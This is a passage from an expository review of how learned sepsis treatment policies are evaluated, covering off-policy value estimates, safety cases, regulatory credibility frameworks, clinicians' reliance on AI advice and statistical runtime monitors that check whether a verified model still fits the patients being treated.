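Reporting has since improved, at least in the better papers. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose fluid and vasopressor doses and a separate program to choose among them. They tested the policy on 500 patients with several estimators and published the diagnostics. Outcome scores range from −1 for death to +1 for survival, with a small discount for delay.

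| Policy | Doubly robust | FQE | ESS out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (estimated) | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| New policy | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Numerical imitation of clinicians | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.46 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

The paper's headline result is that the new policy has a doubly robust advantage of 0.214, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.091 to 0.300. But the weighted correction in that estimate effectively depends on about two patients, and one patient carries two-thirds of the total weight. If stays keep their average length of 9.6 steps, a value of 0.881 implies a mortality of roughly 2 per cent, while the actual mortality was 15.2 per cent.

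The other rows are a better guide to the doubly robust method's accuracy. A network trained only to copy clinicians should score about as well as they do, but its doubly robust value is −0.481. The value for random doses is below −1, which is impossible. FQE gives more sensible values, but it has errors too. The clinicians' weights are all 1, so their doubly robust value is close to their patients' actual average outcome, and FQE's value for them is 0.10 lower. FQE's estimated advantage for the new policy is 0.118, hardly larger than that error.

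Pei and colleagues treat agreement between the two methods as more informative than either alone, because weights and regressions fail in different ways. That is reasonable when the weights are informative. Here, the effective sample size (ESS) is 1.9 and the doubly robust estimate uses predictions from fitted Q evaluation (FQE), so the agreement is weak evidence.

To keep the weights from growing too large, they limited the ratio at each step to between 1/20 and 20, which affected 47 per cent of the ratios. Such a limit reduces variance but leaves some influence to patients who should have almost none. Removing it changed the new policy's value only from 0.881 to 0.877, so the limit is not the main problem here.

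They also tested a version at a hospital in Beijing, where they enforced overlap by mixing the new policy with the clinicians' own. The estimated advantage was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. A mixed policy should have a smaller effect, so this result does not refute the larger figure. It does illustrate that a policy close enough to current practice to evaluate well may differ too little from it to show a clear benefit. They acknowledge most of these limits and describe their values as estimates of utility under a stated protocol, "rather than identified treatment effects or changes in mortality".

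Other recent studies provide less evidence. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their glucocorticoid policy with FQE alone and reported an average value of 1.94, compared with 1.84 for clinicians. These values are too high for the rewards the paper describes. Survival earns +1 and death −1, and 38.6 per cent of the patients died, so the clinicians' average should be about 0.614 − 0.386 = 0.23 before discounting. An alternative reward in the paper adds at most 0.15 a day for up to seven days, which would raise the average to no more than 1.28. In the second database, the clinicians' value was lower, at 1.71, even though fewer patients died (32.3 per cent). An unstated rescaling might explain the high values, but without an explanation, the difference of 0.10 has no clear meaning in lives saved.

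Adiyeke and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to evaluate a policy that chooses drug doses every 15 minutes during surgery. The policy chose the same vasopressor dose as the doctors in 69 per cent of intervals, and the 15,835 operations in the test set averaged 16 intervals each. If agreement were independent from one interval to the next, the policy would match the doctors throughout about 40 operations on vasopressors alone. Having so few matches makes the estimate unstable. The team recognised this and compressed the weights, which steadies the estimate but also moves it away from the new policy's value and towards the value of the doctors' decisions.

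### When agreement with a verified value counts as evidence

A survival probability from a model checker and an off-policy estimate are independent evidence only to the extent that they rely on different data or assumptions. At one extreme, they are the same calculation. If FQE uses a model's clustered states and keeps a separate value for each combination of state and treatment, the best-fitting value is the average over the recorded next states, which is also what a model checker computes from a table of counts. The two methods will then agree exactly when run on the same records, even if the data are flawed.

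Running FQE on new patients checks for sampling error and optimisation bias. Importance sampling on new patients can also reveal missing history, because it uses each patient's actual outcome instead of joining separate steps. In the earlier four-state example with pooled histories, the model estimates survival under the a0 policy at 0.86, but the true probability is 0.79. If clinicians choose the first treatment without regard to prognosis, importance sampling averages the outcomes of patients who received a0 throughout and gives 0.79. FQE on the same states would also give 0.86, the same as the model.

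This check is useful only with a large enough effective sample size (ESS). Confirming a verified survival probability of 0.88 to within two percentage points requires an ESS of about 1,000. With an ESS of 22, the margin is about 14 points, which is too wide to reliably distinguish 0.88 from the clinicians' 0.77.

None of these comparisons can detect the error caused by hidden severity. In the worked example, the model checker, importance sampling, FQE and the doubly robust method all give 0.82 for withholding the drug. Data from new patients at the same hospital would give about 0.82 again. Data from 128 other hospitals might too, if doctors there also recognise severe cases and treat them more often. The AI Clinician's external test therefore guards against choosing a model that scored best of 500 by chance, but much less against confounding.

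An independent check on confounding requires patients whose treatment depended on something other than their condition. Random assignment in a trial guarantees this. Records occasionally provide a close approximation, for instance when a drug shortage or a new hospital protocol changes treatment for everyone at once. Suppose the vasopressor in the worked example ran out for a month, and nothing else about the patients or their care changed. Survival in that state would be about 0.70, while the model predicts 0.82. With 200 patients, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap.

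## Deciding whether the evidence supports use on patients

Before a hospital lets a learned policy influence treatment, someone must state exactly what they claim about patients and which evidence supports each part of the claim. Safety engineers call the result a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) note in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that Britain's nuclear, railway and defence sectors require one, as do the National Health Service's standards for health software in England.

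### A claim about patients

"The policy has a survival probability of 0.8751" is a claim about a transition table. A hospital could act on a claim such as "For adults with sepsis in our intensive-care unit, showing doctors the policy's dose after they have chosen their own does not increase deaths within 90 days." This claim specifies the patients, the setting, the role of the policy and the comparison. It also depends on several assumptions, each of which needs evidence from a test that could have shown it to be false.

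| Assumption | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The installed software recommends the verified doses | A replay of live hospital data through the installed system | Unverified doses for measurements that lie between cluster centroids |
| The policy uses only treatments that the records cover | The model checker's probability that a patient ever receives an untested dose | A probability above zero, with no separate clinical justification |
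| Sampling error is small enough | A worst case over a range of models, or verification on a table built from other patients | A lower limit below current survival |
| The model has the effects of treatment right | Correct predictions where treatment changed for reasons unrelated to the patients' condition | Predictions that are just as accurate after the doses are shuffled |
| No hidden cause explains the apparent benefit | A randomised trial or, failing that, a sensitivity analysis | A conclusion that reverses under confounding that clinicians find plausible |
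| Doctors use the advice as intended | Experiments that include wrong recommendations | Doctors who accept the wrong doses |

Model checking can settle the second row for the modelled states and calculate the worst case in the third, but it contributes almost nothing to the last three rows. The claim depends on every row, so strong evidence for one does not make up for a failure in another.

### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

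Jia and colleagues worked through part of such an argument for a sepsis policy. They began with the clinical workflow, in which a doctor first chooses a dose, then sees the program's recommendation, then makes the final decision. Most advisory systems show their recommendation first. Recording the doctor's initial choice lets researchers measure how much the program changes it.

A team of two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers then looked for ways vasopressor treatment could go wrong. They went through the workflow with a list of guidewords, such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect", and found six hazards. One was a sudden change of dose, the danger that ICU-Sepsis cannot represent. Norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a sharp drop in dose can quickly cause dangerously low blood pressure.

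The team listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change. Five concern the design and training of the program, such as a poor choice of reward or input measurements. The others include a kinked line, a failed pump, test results from the wrong patient and a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation because they trust the program too much. A proof about the policy's choices cannot rule out any of these other causes.

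Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) tested the program itself in an earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They retrained an existing sepsis policy, examined its recommendations for 2,160 patients, and counted the patients for whom the dose ever went from zero to the highest of five levels, or the reverse, in a single step. They then trained a modified policy that received the change from the previous dose as an extra input and was penalized for jumps of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

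| Policy | Patients with such a jump | Share of decisions that include a vasopressor | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.6% | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original learned policy | 35% | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified policy | 7.9% | 24% | 8.07 |

This is convincing evidence that the original policy had a serious fault. The fault was not apparent from the policy's estimated value, which was well above the clinicians'. The modification removed more than three-quarters of the jumps, but it also removed about three-quarters of the policy's estimated advantage over clinicians. We cannot tell from the estimates whether this happened because much of that advantage depended on abrupt changes, whose harm the model cannot represent, or because the constraint also ruled out some good treatment.

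It is less clear that the modified policy is safe enough. The requirement was that sudden changes "shall be close to clinician practice", and Jia and colleagues judged that the policy met it, although the policy still made such changes at three times the clinicians' rate. Without a numerical limit set in advance, almost any improvement could pass. The threshold also misses some large changes. A drop from the typical dose at the highest level (0.786) to that at the lowest non-zero level (0.04) is 0.746, just small enough to be neither penalized nor counted. Jia and colleagues report that the recommendations became much smoother overall, so the policy probably did not make many changes just below the threshold, but a reviewer should ask for the full distribution of changes.

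The test also used recorded patients, whose condition at each step reflected the clinicians' earlier doses. If doctors had followed the policy, the patients would have reached different states. Model checking can help because it follows the policy's own choices from step to step. The earlier query for abrupt stops would give the probability that a patient in the model ever experiences one.

The top claim of the written safety case is that the risk of giving both fluids and vasopressors is under control, but Jia and colleagues mark the branches for fluids and for the other vasopressor hazards as undeveloped. One completed branch, the claim that doctors can interpret the recommendations, is also weakly supported. Its evidence is a ranking, averaged over all patients, of the measurements that best predict whether the policy gives any vasopressor at all. That ranking would not help a doctor decide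 whether the dose recommended for a particular patient is a mistake.

### Four unsafe decisions

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied a similar method to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They worked with expert clinicians to define four situations in which a particular decision would count as unsafe, then counted how often clinicians in MIMIC-III had made those unsafe decisions across 984,269 decision points.

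| Situation | Unsafe decision | Times the situation arose | Clinicians' unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluids | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure, but signs of excess fluid | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

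The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe choices than clinicians in three of the situations. In one of the three, a rare situation, the difference was not statistically significant. The significance test treats all decisions as independent, although many come from the same patients, so the other differences are less certain than their p-values suggest.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for every unsafe decision, chosen by trial and error. On the same data, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original policy made 20,079, and the retrained policy made 18,929, 12 per cent fewer than the clinicians.

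That is a small reduction for decisions the paper calls "obviously" dangerous. A penalty only makes an action less attractive. Because these definitions depend only on current measurements and a dose, a simple filter could block all 18,929, and a step-wise verifier could prove that none remained. The AI Clinician's clusters may also have limited the reduction. The original design gives every patient in a cluster the same recommendation. If the retrained version kept that design, two patients in the same cluster with blood pressures of 50 and 60 would get the same dose.

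A filter would be right only if the four definitions are right, and the clinicians' figures raise some doubt about them. Doctors left more than half of the very low blood pressures essentially untreated. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, and suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients were probably receiving end-of-life care, despite attempts to exclude them. Others may have needed unusually high blood pressure because of a brain injury. Some of the 21,489 decisions were surely errors, but the records do not show how many. A hospital could use the definitions to trigger a warning that a doctor can override by giving a reason. The overrides would also show how often the definitions are wrong.

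Festor and colleagues claim that making the policy safer reduced its performance only a little, based on estimated values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for clinicians. If these values use the AI Clinician's original scale of −100 to +100, the 0 implies that half of the clinicians' patients died, when fewer than one in five did, and the 99.5 implies that almost nobody would die under the original policy. These are not credible estimates of survival, so they can't show that the penalty was harmless. Festor and colleagues describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient, and they did not assess the outcomes of the decisions they labelled safe or unsafe.

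### What a regulator asks about a model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a general method for judging models in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The method builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan went through the method's nine steps in a 2024 webinar with the same title as the FDA document.

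The first step is to state the question of interest, which must concern the real world and be more specific than "is the device safe?". For example, the question could be whether a metal implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load. The second step is to define the context of use, which describes what the model's output and other evidence will each contribute to the answer. The third is to assess model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision could do.

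A sepsis policy could cause deaths. The model's influence on the decision to use the policy depends on the other evidence. If the verified survival probability is the main argument for use, the model's influence is high and it needs very strong support. Its influence is much lower if a randomised trial has measured survival and the model only helps to find rare dangerous sequences. A transition table could be adequate for finding those sequences even if it is far from adequate as the main evidence about survival.

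The manufacturer then plans what evidence to collect, decides how rigorous it must be for that level of risk, and explains why it would be enough. The FDA recommends discussing this plan with the agency before collecting the evidence. Afterwards the manufacturer assesses whether the results support the intended use, because a planned test can fail.

The framework distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means checking that the software correctly implements the mathematical model and estimating the numerical error, which requires no observations of the world. Validation means checking how accurately the model represents the world. The agreement between Gross's best survival probability and the one Choudhary and colleagues calculated is verification. The match between simulated and recorded survival is closer to calibration, because the model was fitted to those same records.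 ICU-Sepsis has no evidence from independent patients, so a submission could include an exact result from a model checker but no validation.

The guidance covers models based on physics, physiology or other first principles, including the first-principles parts of hybrid models. It excludes purely statistical and machine-learning models, which seem to include tables of recorded frequencies like ICU-Sepsis. The guidance's questions are still the right ones to ask about these models. FDA's separate framework for AI models in drug submissions begins with the same three steps.

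Other rules apply to the product itself. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer specifies future changes to a device and how it will test them. Under such a plan, a manufacturer could retrain a policy within stated limits without a new submission each time. In the European Union, the 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts software in its highest risk class if the treatment decisions it informs could cause death. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds requirements for data quality, human oversight and risk management to AI devices that an outside body must assess. None of these rules specifies how accurate a model of sepsis must be.

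### The diabetes simulator

In 2008, the FDA accepted simulated patients in place of animal trials for closed-loop insulin control, in which a program reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump for someone with type 1 diabetes. The simulator, known as UVA/Padova, came from the universities of Virginia and Padua.

The simulator is a set of equations for how glucose and insulin move through the gut, blood, liver and other tissues. Its developers based the equations on experiments that used chemical tracers to follow glucose after a meal in about 200 people without diabetes, then adapted them to type 1 diabetes. The accepted version had 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009), by Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, compared them with real patients. The virtual patients reproduced the range of responses to insulin found in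 people with type 1 diabetes, glucose readings from trials in children, and the course of deliberately induced low blood sugar in adults.

The variety among the simulated patients mattered as much as the average, because a controller that works for a typical patient may give too much insulin to an unusually sensitive one. An animal trial shows little about how people differ, so the simulator was better than the animal trials it replaced. That is a much easier standard to meet than being accurate enough to replace human trials.

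The acceptance let researchers go from simulation to supervised studies in people. The early simulator represented little more than a single meal, and its developers did not describe a version that covered a whole day until 2018. Nor did the acceptance establish that any controller was safe at home, where sensors drift, infusion lines leak and people exercise or misjudge their meals. Human trials were still needed to test safety under those conditions. In a six-month randomised trial published in 2019, 168 people with type 1 diabetes used either a closed-loop system or a sensor and pump without automatic control. The share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61 to 71 per cent with the closed loop and stayed at 59 per cent without it. One person in the closed-loop group developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin.

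Sepsis has no comparable simulator. Festor and colleagues say this is one reason safety limits are so hard to define, because nobody can explore them without putting patients at risk. Glucose control involves one main drug, and a sensor measures glucose every few minutes, so an error in the model shows up within hours. In sepsis, several organs fail at once, much of the treatment is missing from the model, and the outcome may come weeks later.

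Li, Li and Li (2026) draw a similar contrast for the heart in *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*. Personalised heart models have done well at finding where to treat abnormal rhythms, since the anatomy is stable and the treatment is a single procedure. Patients on pumps that support a failing heart are harder to model, because their condition changes by the hour while staff adjust the pump and several drugs together.

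Their review also finds the same circularity as in the verification of Gross's network. In one study of weaning patients from such pumps, the researchers tested their simulator's forecasts on held-out patients, and this test supports the forecasts. But they estimated the learned policy's value inside the simulator, which mostly checks the simulator against itself.

### Trying the policies on new patients

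Li and colleagues describe a sequence of studies that a learned policy should pass through. After retrospective evaluation, the policy runs silently, and the system records its recommendations without showing them to doctors. Researchers then study how staff use it, and finally compare patient outcomes in a randomised trial. As early as 2020, *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* aimed to provide a route from retrospective learning to prospective testing that would satisfy regulators.

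Silent running is cheap and safe. Unlike old records, it shows whether measurements arrive in time, whether the software assigns patients to the right states, and how often it would recommend an untested dose or a sudden change. It can also show whether the model predicts the outcomes of the treatment patients actually receive. It can't show what would have happened under the recommended treatment, because nobody received it.

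Few treatment policies have reached even silent prospective testing. Li and colleagues found in September 2026 that nobody had run any such test of a learned policy for weaning patients off heart pumps. For fluids in sepsis, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concluded in May 2026 that most of the evidence was still retrospective and useful mainly for generating hypotheses.

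Research on insulin dosing has gone further, to a small feasibility trial of RL-DITR, a reinforcement learning system that adjusts insulin in type 2 diabetes. Its developers published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. In 16 hospital patients, average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. This shows that a hospital can use such a system and that patients' glucose can improve during its use. But the trial had no control group, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the system. Glucose often falls when hospital patients eat a controlled diet and receive close attention.

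A much larger study, published in *JAMA* in 2025, used reinforcement learning to learn when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in septic shock. The learned rule would have given the drug to 87 per cent of patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31 per cent. After statistical adjustment, patients whose care matched the rule were less likely to die. This result is a good reason for a trial, but the study applied the rule retrospectively, to patients whom doctors had already treated, so the result has the same exposure to unmeasured confounding as other off-policy estimates.

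Sepsis alarms warn clinicians but don't choose treatments, so prospective results for alarms don't show that AI treatment works, though they are sometimes taken as support for it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports a study of an alarm called TREWS, in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. The comparison was not randomised, and clinicians may respond faster to clearer cases. The review also reports that an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, another widely used alarm, found that it caught only 33 per cent of cases.

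Some researchers doubt that randomised trials are practical for such tools. Jia and colleagues cite a proposal to instead compare outcomes before and after a tool is introduced, because running two workflows side by side could confuse staff. That comparison would mix the policy's effects with those of anything else that changed. In the Michigan diuretic study, for example, mortality rose between the two periods with no new policy.

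The larger the claimed benefit, the fewer patients a trial needs to detect it. If a policy raised survival from 0.77 to 0.88, as ICU-Sepsis suggests, a trial with about 185 patients in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. An improvement of two percentage points would need about 6,700 in each group. If doctors followed only half of the advice and this halved the benefit, the trial would need roughly four times as many patients. Claims of very large benefits can therefore be tested with fairly few patients, and anyone who makes one has little excuse for relying on retrospective estimates indefinitely.

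### How doctors respond to the advice

Most proposals leave the final decision to a doctor, who is supposed to catch the program's errors and sometimes will. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost through the skin and breath, which electronic records don't capture. A program may misjudge the patient's fluid balance and recommend more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient is already swollen with it.

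Experiments suggest that this protection is unreliable. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* gave 86 intensive-care doctors sepsis cases with dose suggestions from the AI Clinician. The suggestions strongly influenced what the doctors prescribed. Adding a simple explanation did not increase that influence, and how useful the doctors found the explanations did not predict whether they changed their prescriptions. Doctors' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether they rely too much on a system.

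Influence is harmful only when the advice is wrong, and Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice on diagnosis in a 2023 experiment published in *JAMA*. Without help, hospital clinicians judged the causes of acute respiratory failure correctly 73 per cent of the time. A reasonably accurate AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Explanations that should have revealed the bias did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy. Choosing a vasopressor dose is a different task, but doctors are unlikely to catch errors more easily where there is no agreed right answer.

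Doctors may also be most open to advice where the evidence for it is weakest. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians discussing a sepsis case were sceptical of AI for routine steps such as the first fluids. They were more receptive to it for complex decisions such as later fluids and the choice of vasopressor, often on condition that they trusted the data. Five clinicians are too few to prove much, but their preference is understandable because doctors don't need advice when they already know what to do.

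None of these experiments tested the effect of the word "verified". It seems likely to increase trust, and few doctors will know that it refers to a calculation within a model. The message "this dose gives the best survival in a model of patients treated between 2001 and 2012" would be more accurate, though less impressive. The label must also be removed when a patient falls outside the policy's intended use. A policy built from data on adults with sepsis will still return a dose for a child, or for someone whose low blood pressure comes from bleeding. The software should withhold the dose in such cases, and also when clinicians rarely gave the recommended treatment to similar patients.

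Doctors' reliance on a system also affects the regulatory argument. Under the FDA framework, a model has less influence if its output is one source of information among several. A manufacturer could therefore claim a lower risk by describing its system as advisory, but the system's actual influence is high if doctors nearly always follow its advice. The workflow that Jia and colleagues designed could measure this reliance, because it records the doctor's dose before and after the recommendation appears.

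They also argue that it keeps an accountable doctor in charge. That settles who signs the prescription, but not who is at fault when it is wrong. A doctor can reasonably be held responsible for ignoring visible signs that a patient has too much fluid, but it is harder to blame the doctor for a biased transition probability that only the developers could have found. The safety case can assign responsibility in advance: the developer for the model and the stated limits of use, the hospital for the data feeds and training, and the doctor for what is visible at the bedside.

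### The risk of leaving care as it is

Withholding a policy may also be unsafe, because unaided care fails too. More than 40 per cent of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, and experts still disagree about how to balance fluids against vasopressors. Clinicians suddenly changed the vasopressor dose in 2.6 per cent of Jia and colleagues' test patients. In Festor and colleagues' data, clinicians gave the highest vasopressor dose nearly 3,000 times to patients whose blood pressure was already high. Some of these doses had a good reason, but others may have been continued by mistake.

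An imperfect system is worth using if it makes care better than it would otherwise be, counting both the errors it causes and those it prevents. This favours starting with narrow uses. A warning that a patient with high blood pressure is still on the maximum vasopressor dose needs no estimate of 90-day survival, and a doctor can check it in seconds. The current evidence could justify a supervised trial of such a warning. For a policy that chooses every dose of fluids and vasopressors, the evidence supports silent running and, if that goes well, a randomised trial, but not routine use.

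## Monitoring the model after deployment

A runtime monitor is a program that compares what happens in use with what the verified model allows or predicts. Tests before deployment cover only past patients, so a hospital needs a monitor to learn whether the model fits the patients it is treating now. One observation can contradict a model that specifies exactly what must happen, but it takes many to refute a model that gives only probabilities. In sepsis, some of the most important observations are not available for three months.

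### Turning a proof into checks

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method that derives monitors from a safety proof. Their example is a water tank whose controller sets the flow f, in litres per second, and must keep the level x between 0 and a maximum m. The controller runs at least once every ε seconds, and the verified model lets it choose any flow that satisfies

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε.

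The tank then cannot overflow before the controller runs again, provided that the level really changes by f × t in t seconds.

Take a 100-litre tank that contains 90 litres, with a controller that runs at least every 20 seconds. ModelPlex produces three monitors for it:

- The controller monitor checks the chosen action. The highest permitted inflow is 0.5 litres per second, so it would reject 0.8 and substitute a fail-safe action, such as closing the valves.
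- The model monitor checks the physics. After 10 seconds at 0.4 litres per second, the level should be 94 litres, give or take a small tolerance. If the sensor reads 96, the proof no longer applies to this tank.
- The prediction monitor allows for a limited deviation from the model. If the real inflow could exceed the chosen one by 0.2 litres per second, it would reject 0.4, because 0.6 × 20 = 12 litres would overflow the tank.

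An alarm that monitored only the water level would be simpler but would sound only after the tank had overflowed. A theorem prover derives the ModelPlex checks and proves that any run that passes them complies with the model. The prediction monitor also needs a limit on how far reality can deviate from the model. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee about the future is possible without one.

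The controller monitor transfers easily to sepsis. It can check that the software recommended the verified dose for the patient's state and that the dose was admissible in that state, and a single failed check shows a fault. The model monitor is much harder to transfer because ICU-Sepsis does not specify what must happen to a patient.

### Learning under several candidate models

Fulton and Platzer used ModelPlex monitors in 2018 to restrict what a learning program may try. While observations fit the model, the program may choose only actions that the proof covers. After an observation that does not fit, it may choose any action. The restriction is lifted because the covered actions are known to be safe only in the model, and they may be the wrong ones when the model is wrong. The program then has no safety guarantee. Allowing any action would be unacceptable in medicine, because evidence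 against the model does not show that an untested dose is safe.

A year later, Fulton and Platzer, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single model with a set of candidate models. The program takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and it discards a candidate when an observation contradicts it. As the set shrinks, more actions become available. One version of the program also favours safe actions whose results would help distinguish the candidates.

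The method was tested on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor changed the effect of each acceleration command. Over 1,000 training episodes, the program had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than the 2018 method. The safety theorem assumes that one of the candidate models is accurate, and the experiment was designed to meet that assumption. If observations eliminated every candidate, the published algorithm would permit every action because it would have no constraints left. Hospital software should stop making recommendations when this happens.

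### Why one death proves little

Suppose a model predicts a 5 per cent risk of death at the next step under a treatment, and the patient dies. That death is only weak evidence against the model, because a 5 per cent risk implies that some patients will die. Strong evidence would require a pattern of outcomes across many patients.

A transition with probability zero is an exception, because one occurrence refutes the model. But many transitions in ICU-Sepsis have probability zero only because the counts were small. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever one of them occurred would be useless, so the model needs a small, nonzero upper limit on the probability of each unseen transition.

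### Waiting for deaths

The most direct check compares deaths with the verified survival probability. If the model promises 0.875 and the truth is 0.80, a one-sided 5 per cent test with 80 per cent power needs

n = [(1.645 × √(0.875 × 0.125) + 0.842 × √(0.80 × 0.20)) / 0.075]² ≈ 138 patients.

About 28 of them would die, compared with the 17 the model predicted. If the true survival probability were 0.85, the test would need about 1,140 patients.

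An intensive-care unit that treats 20 patients a month under the policy would take seven months to treat 138 patients. If the outcome is 90-day mortality, the unit would wait another three months for the last result and would treat 60 more patients in that time. Among all 198 patients, about 15 more would die than the model predicted.

Hospital deaths are known sooner, but ICU-Sepsis has a single death state, so it does not predict them separately. The unit also cannot count each result as it becomes known, because a death on day 3 is known that day, while survival takes 90 days to confirm. The early count would therefore overstate the death rate.

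The comparison should also use each patient's own predicted survival, which a model checker can compute from their first state. Otherwise a run of sicker patients could trigger the alarm even if the model was accurate for all of them.

### Looking at the data more than once

The figure of 138 assumes a single test, with its timing fixed in advance. If the unit instead tested each month's patients separately at the 5 per cent level, it would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

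Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) solve this problem in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* with a monitor that bets against the model. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and stakes all of it on each observation, at odds that are fair if the model is right. In the survival example, a suitable bet multiplies the wealth by 1.6 after a death and by 0.914 after a survival. If the model is right, the average multiplier is 0.125 × 1.6 + 0.875 × 0.914 = 1, so the wealth is not expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the monitor runs or how often anyone checks it.

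If true survival is 0.80, the wealth typically grows by about 2.3 per cent per patient and takes an average of about 145 patients to reach 20. For an 80 per cent chance of an alarm, the unit would need roughly 200 patients instead of 138, because the test allows it to stop at any time. These figures are optimistic because the bet was designed for a true survival of exactly 0.80, a value that a real monitor would have to estimate.

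A higher alarm level makes false alarms less likely but delays detection. Lowering the false-alarm probability to 1 per cent means waiting until the wealth reaches 100, which raises the average delay from about 145 patients to about 217.

A long period without problems can make this monitor slow to raise an alarm. While the model is right, the wealth shrinks by about 2 per cent per patient. After 500 such patients, or about two years, it would be roughly 1/18,000. If survival then fell to 0.80, the alarm would take about 585 more patients on average. Restarting the monitor with a wealth of 1 every year avoids most of this delay, but the 5 per cent limit on false alarms then applies to each year separately.

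### Four-hourly transitions

Each patient in ICU-Sepsis makes about 11 transitions under the best policy, and most of them are visible within four hours. If the model gives a 10 per cent chance of deterioration at each step and the true chance is 15 per cent, a well-chosen bet needs about 260 transitions on average to detect the error. Twenty-four patients would supply that many in little more than a month. But the last transition in a patient's record can cover almost three months of care, and an error there takes as long to detect as it would from 90-day deaths.

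Henzinger and colleagues designed their alignment monitor for step-by-step predictions. After each transition, it scores the probabilities the model gave beforehand for the next state. It can use the Brier score, for example, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened (1 for the state that occurred, 0 for the others), so a lower score is better. If the model gives "stable" 0.80, "worse" 0.15 and "died" 0.05, and the patient stabilises, the score is 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.065. If the patient dies, it is 1.565.

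The monitor reports an interval for the model's average expected score so far. With a chosen confidence, such as 95 per cent, the interval contains the true average at every step of the run. This guarantee holds even if the patients do not follow a Markov process or their behaviour changes over time. It does not cover future predictions, so a good record does not rule out a later change.

A score is hard to interpret on its own, because even a perfect model scores badly when outcomes are uncertain. In the example above, the correct probabilities have an expected score of 0.335, so Henzinger and colleagues also built a version that compares two models on the same observations.

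Tests of the monitor used eight Markov chains from a standard benchmark collection, with five runs of 1,000 steps for each comparison. When the probabilities were inverted, so that likely transitions became unlikely, the monitor identified the true chain as the better model after an average of 29 to 52 observations. When random noise was added instead, it needed 71 to 105 observations for five of the chains and reached no decision for the other three. A hospital does not have the true chain, but it could compare its model with a table built from more recent patients.

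### A blind spot in prediction scores

Kurečka and colleagues show that a monitor based on prediction scores can miss a large error. In their example, an agent moves left or right along a line of 13 cells. The model gives each intended move a 75 per cent chance of success, with an interval from 65 to 85 per cent. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so rightward moves succeed 95 per cent of the time and leftward moves only 55 per cent.

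Failures occur 5 per cent of the time in one direction and 45 per cent in the other. If the agent chooses both directions equally often, the average is 25 per cent, as the model predicts, so the score-based monitor cannot detect the wind. A sepsis model could have the same problem if it predicted 20 per cent mortality for each of two equally common treatments when the true figures were 10 and 30 per cent.

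When the agent moves left 90 per cent of the time, the errors no longer cancel, and the monitors differ mainly in speed.

| Monitor | Average steps before an alarm |
|---|---|
| Estimates every transition separately | 2,100 |
| Uses prediction scores | 1,200 |
| Also uses the agent's position | 350 |
| Knows the true probabilities | 130 |

Position helps because the wind is the same in every cell, so evidence from one cell applies to all the others. The monitor that Kurečka and colleagues propose divides its starting wealth equally among 300 betting rules, which use features such as position in different ways. The rules that fit the real process soon hold most of the wealth.

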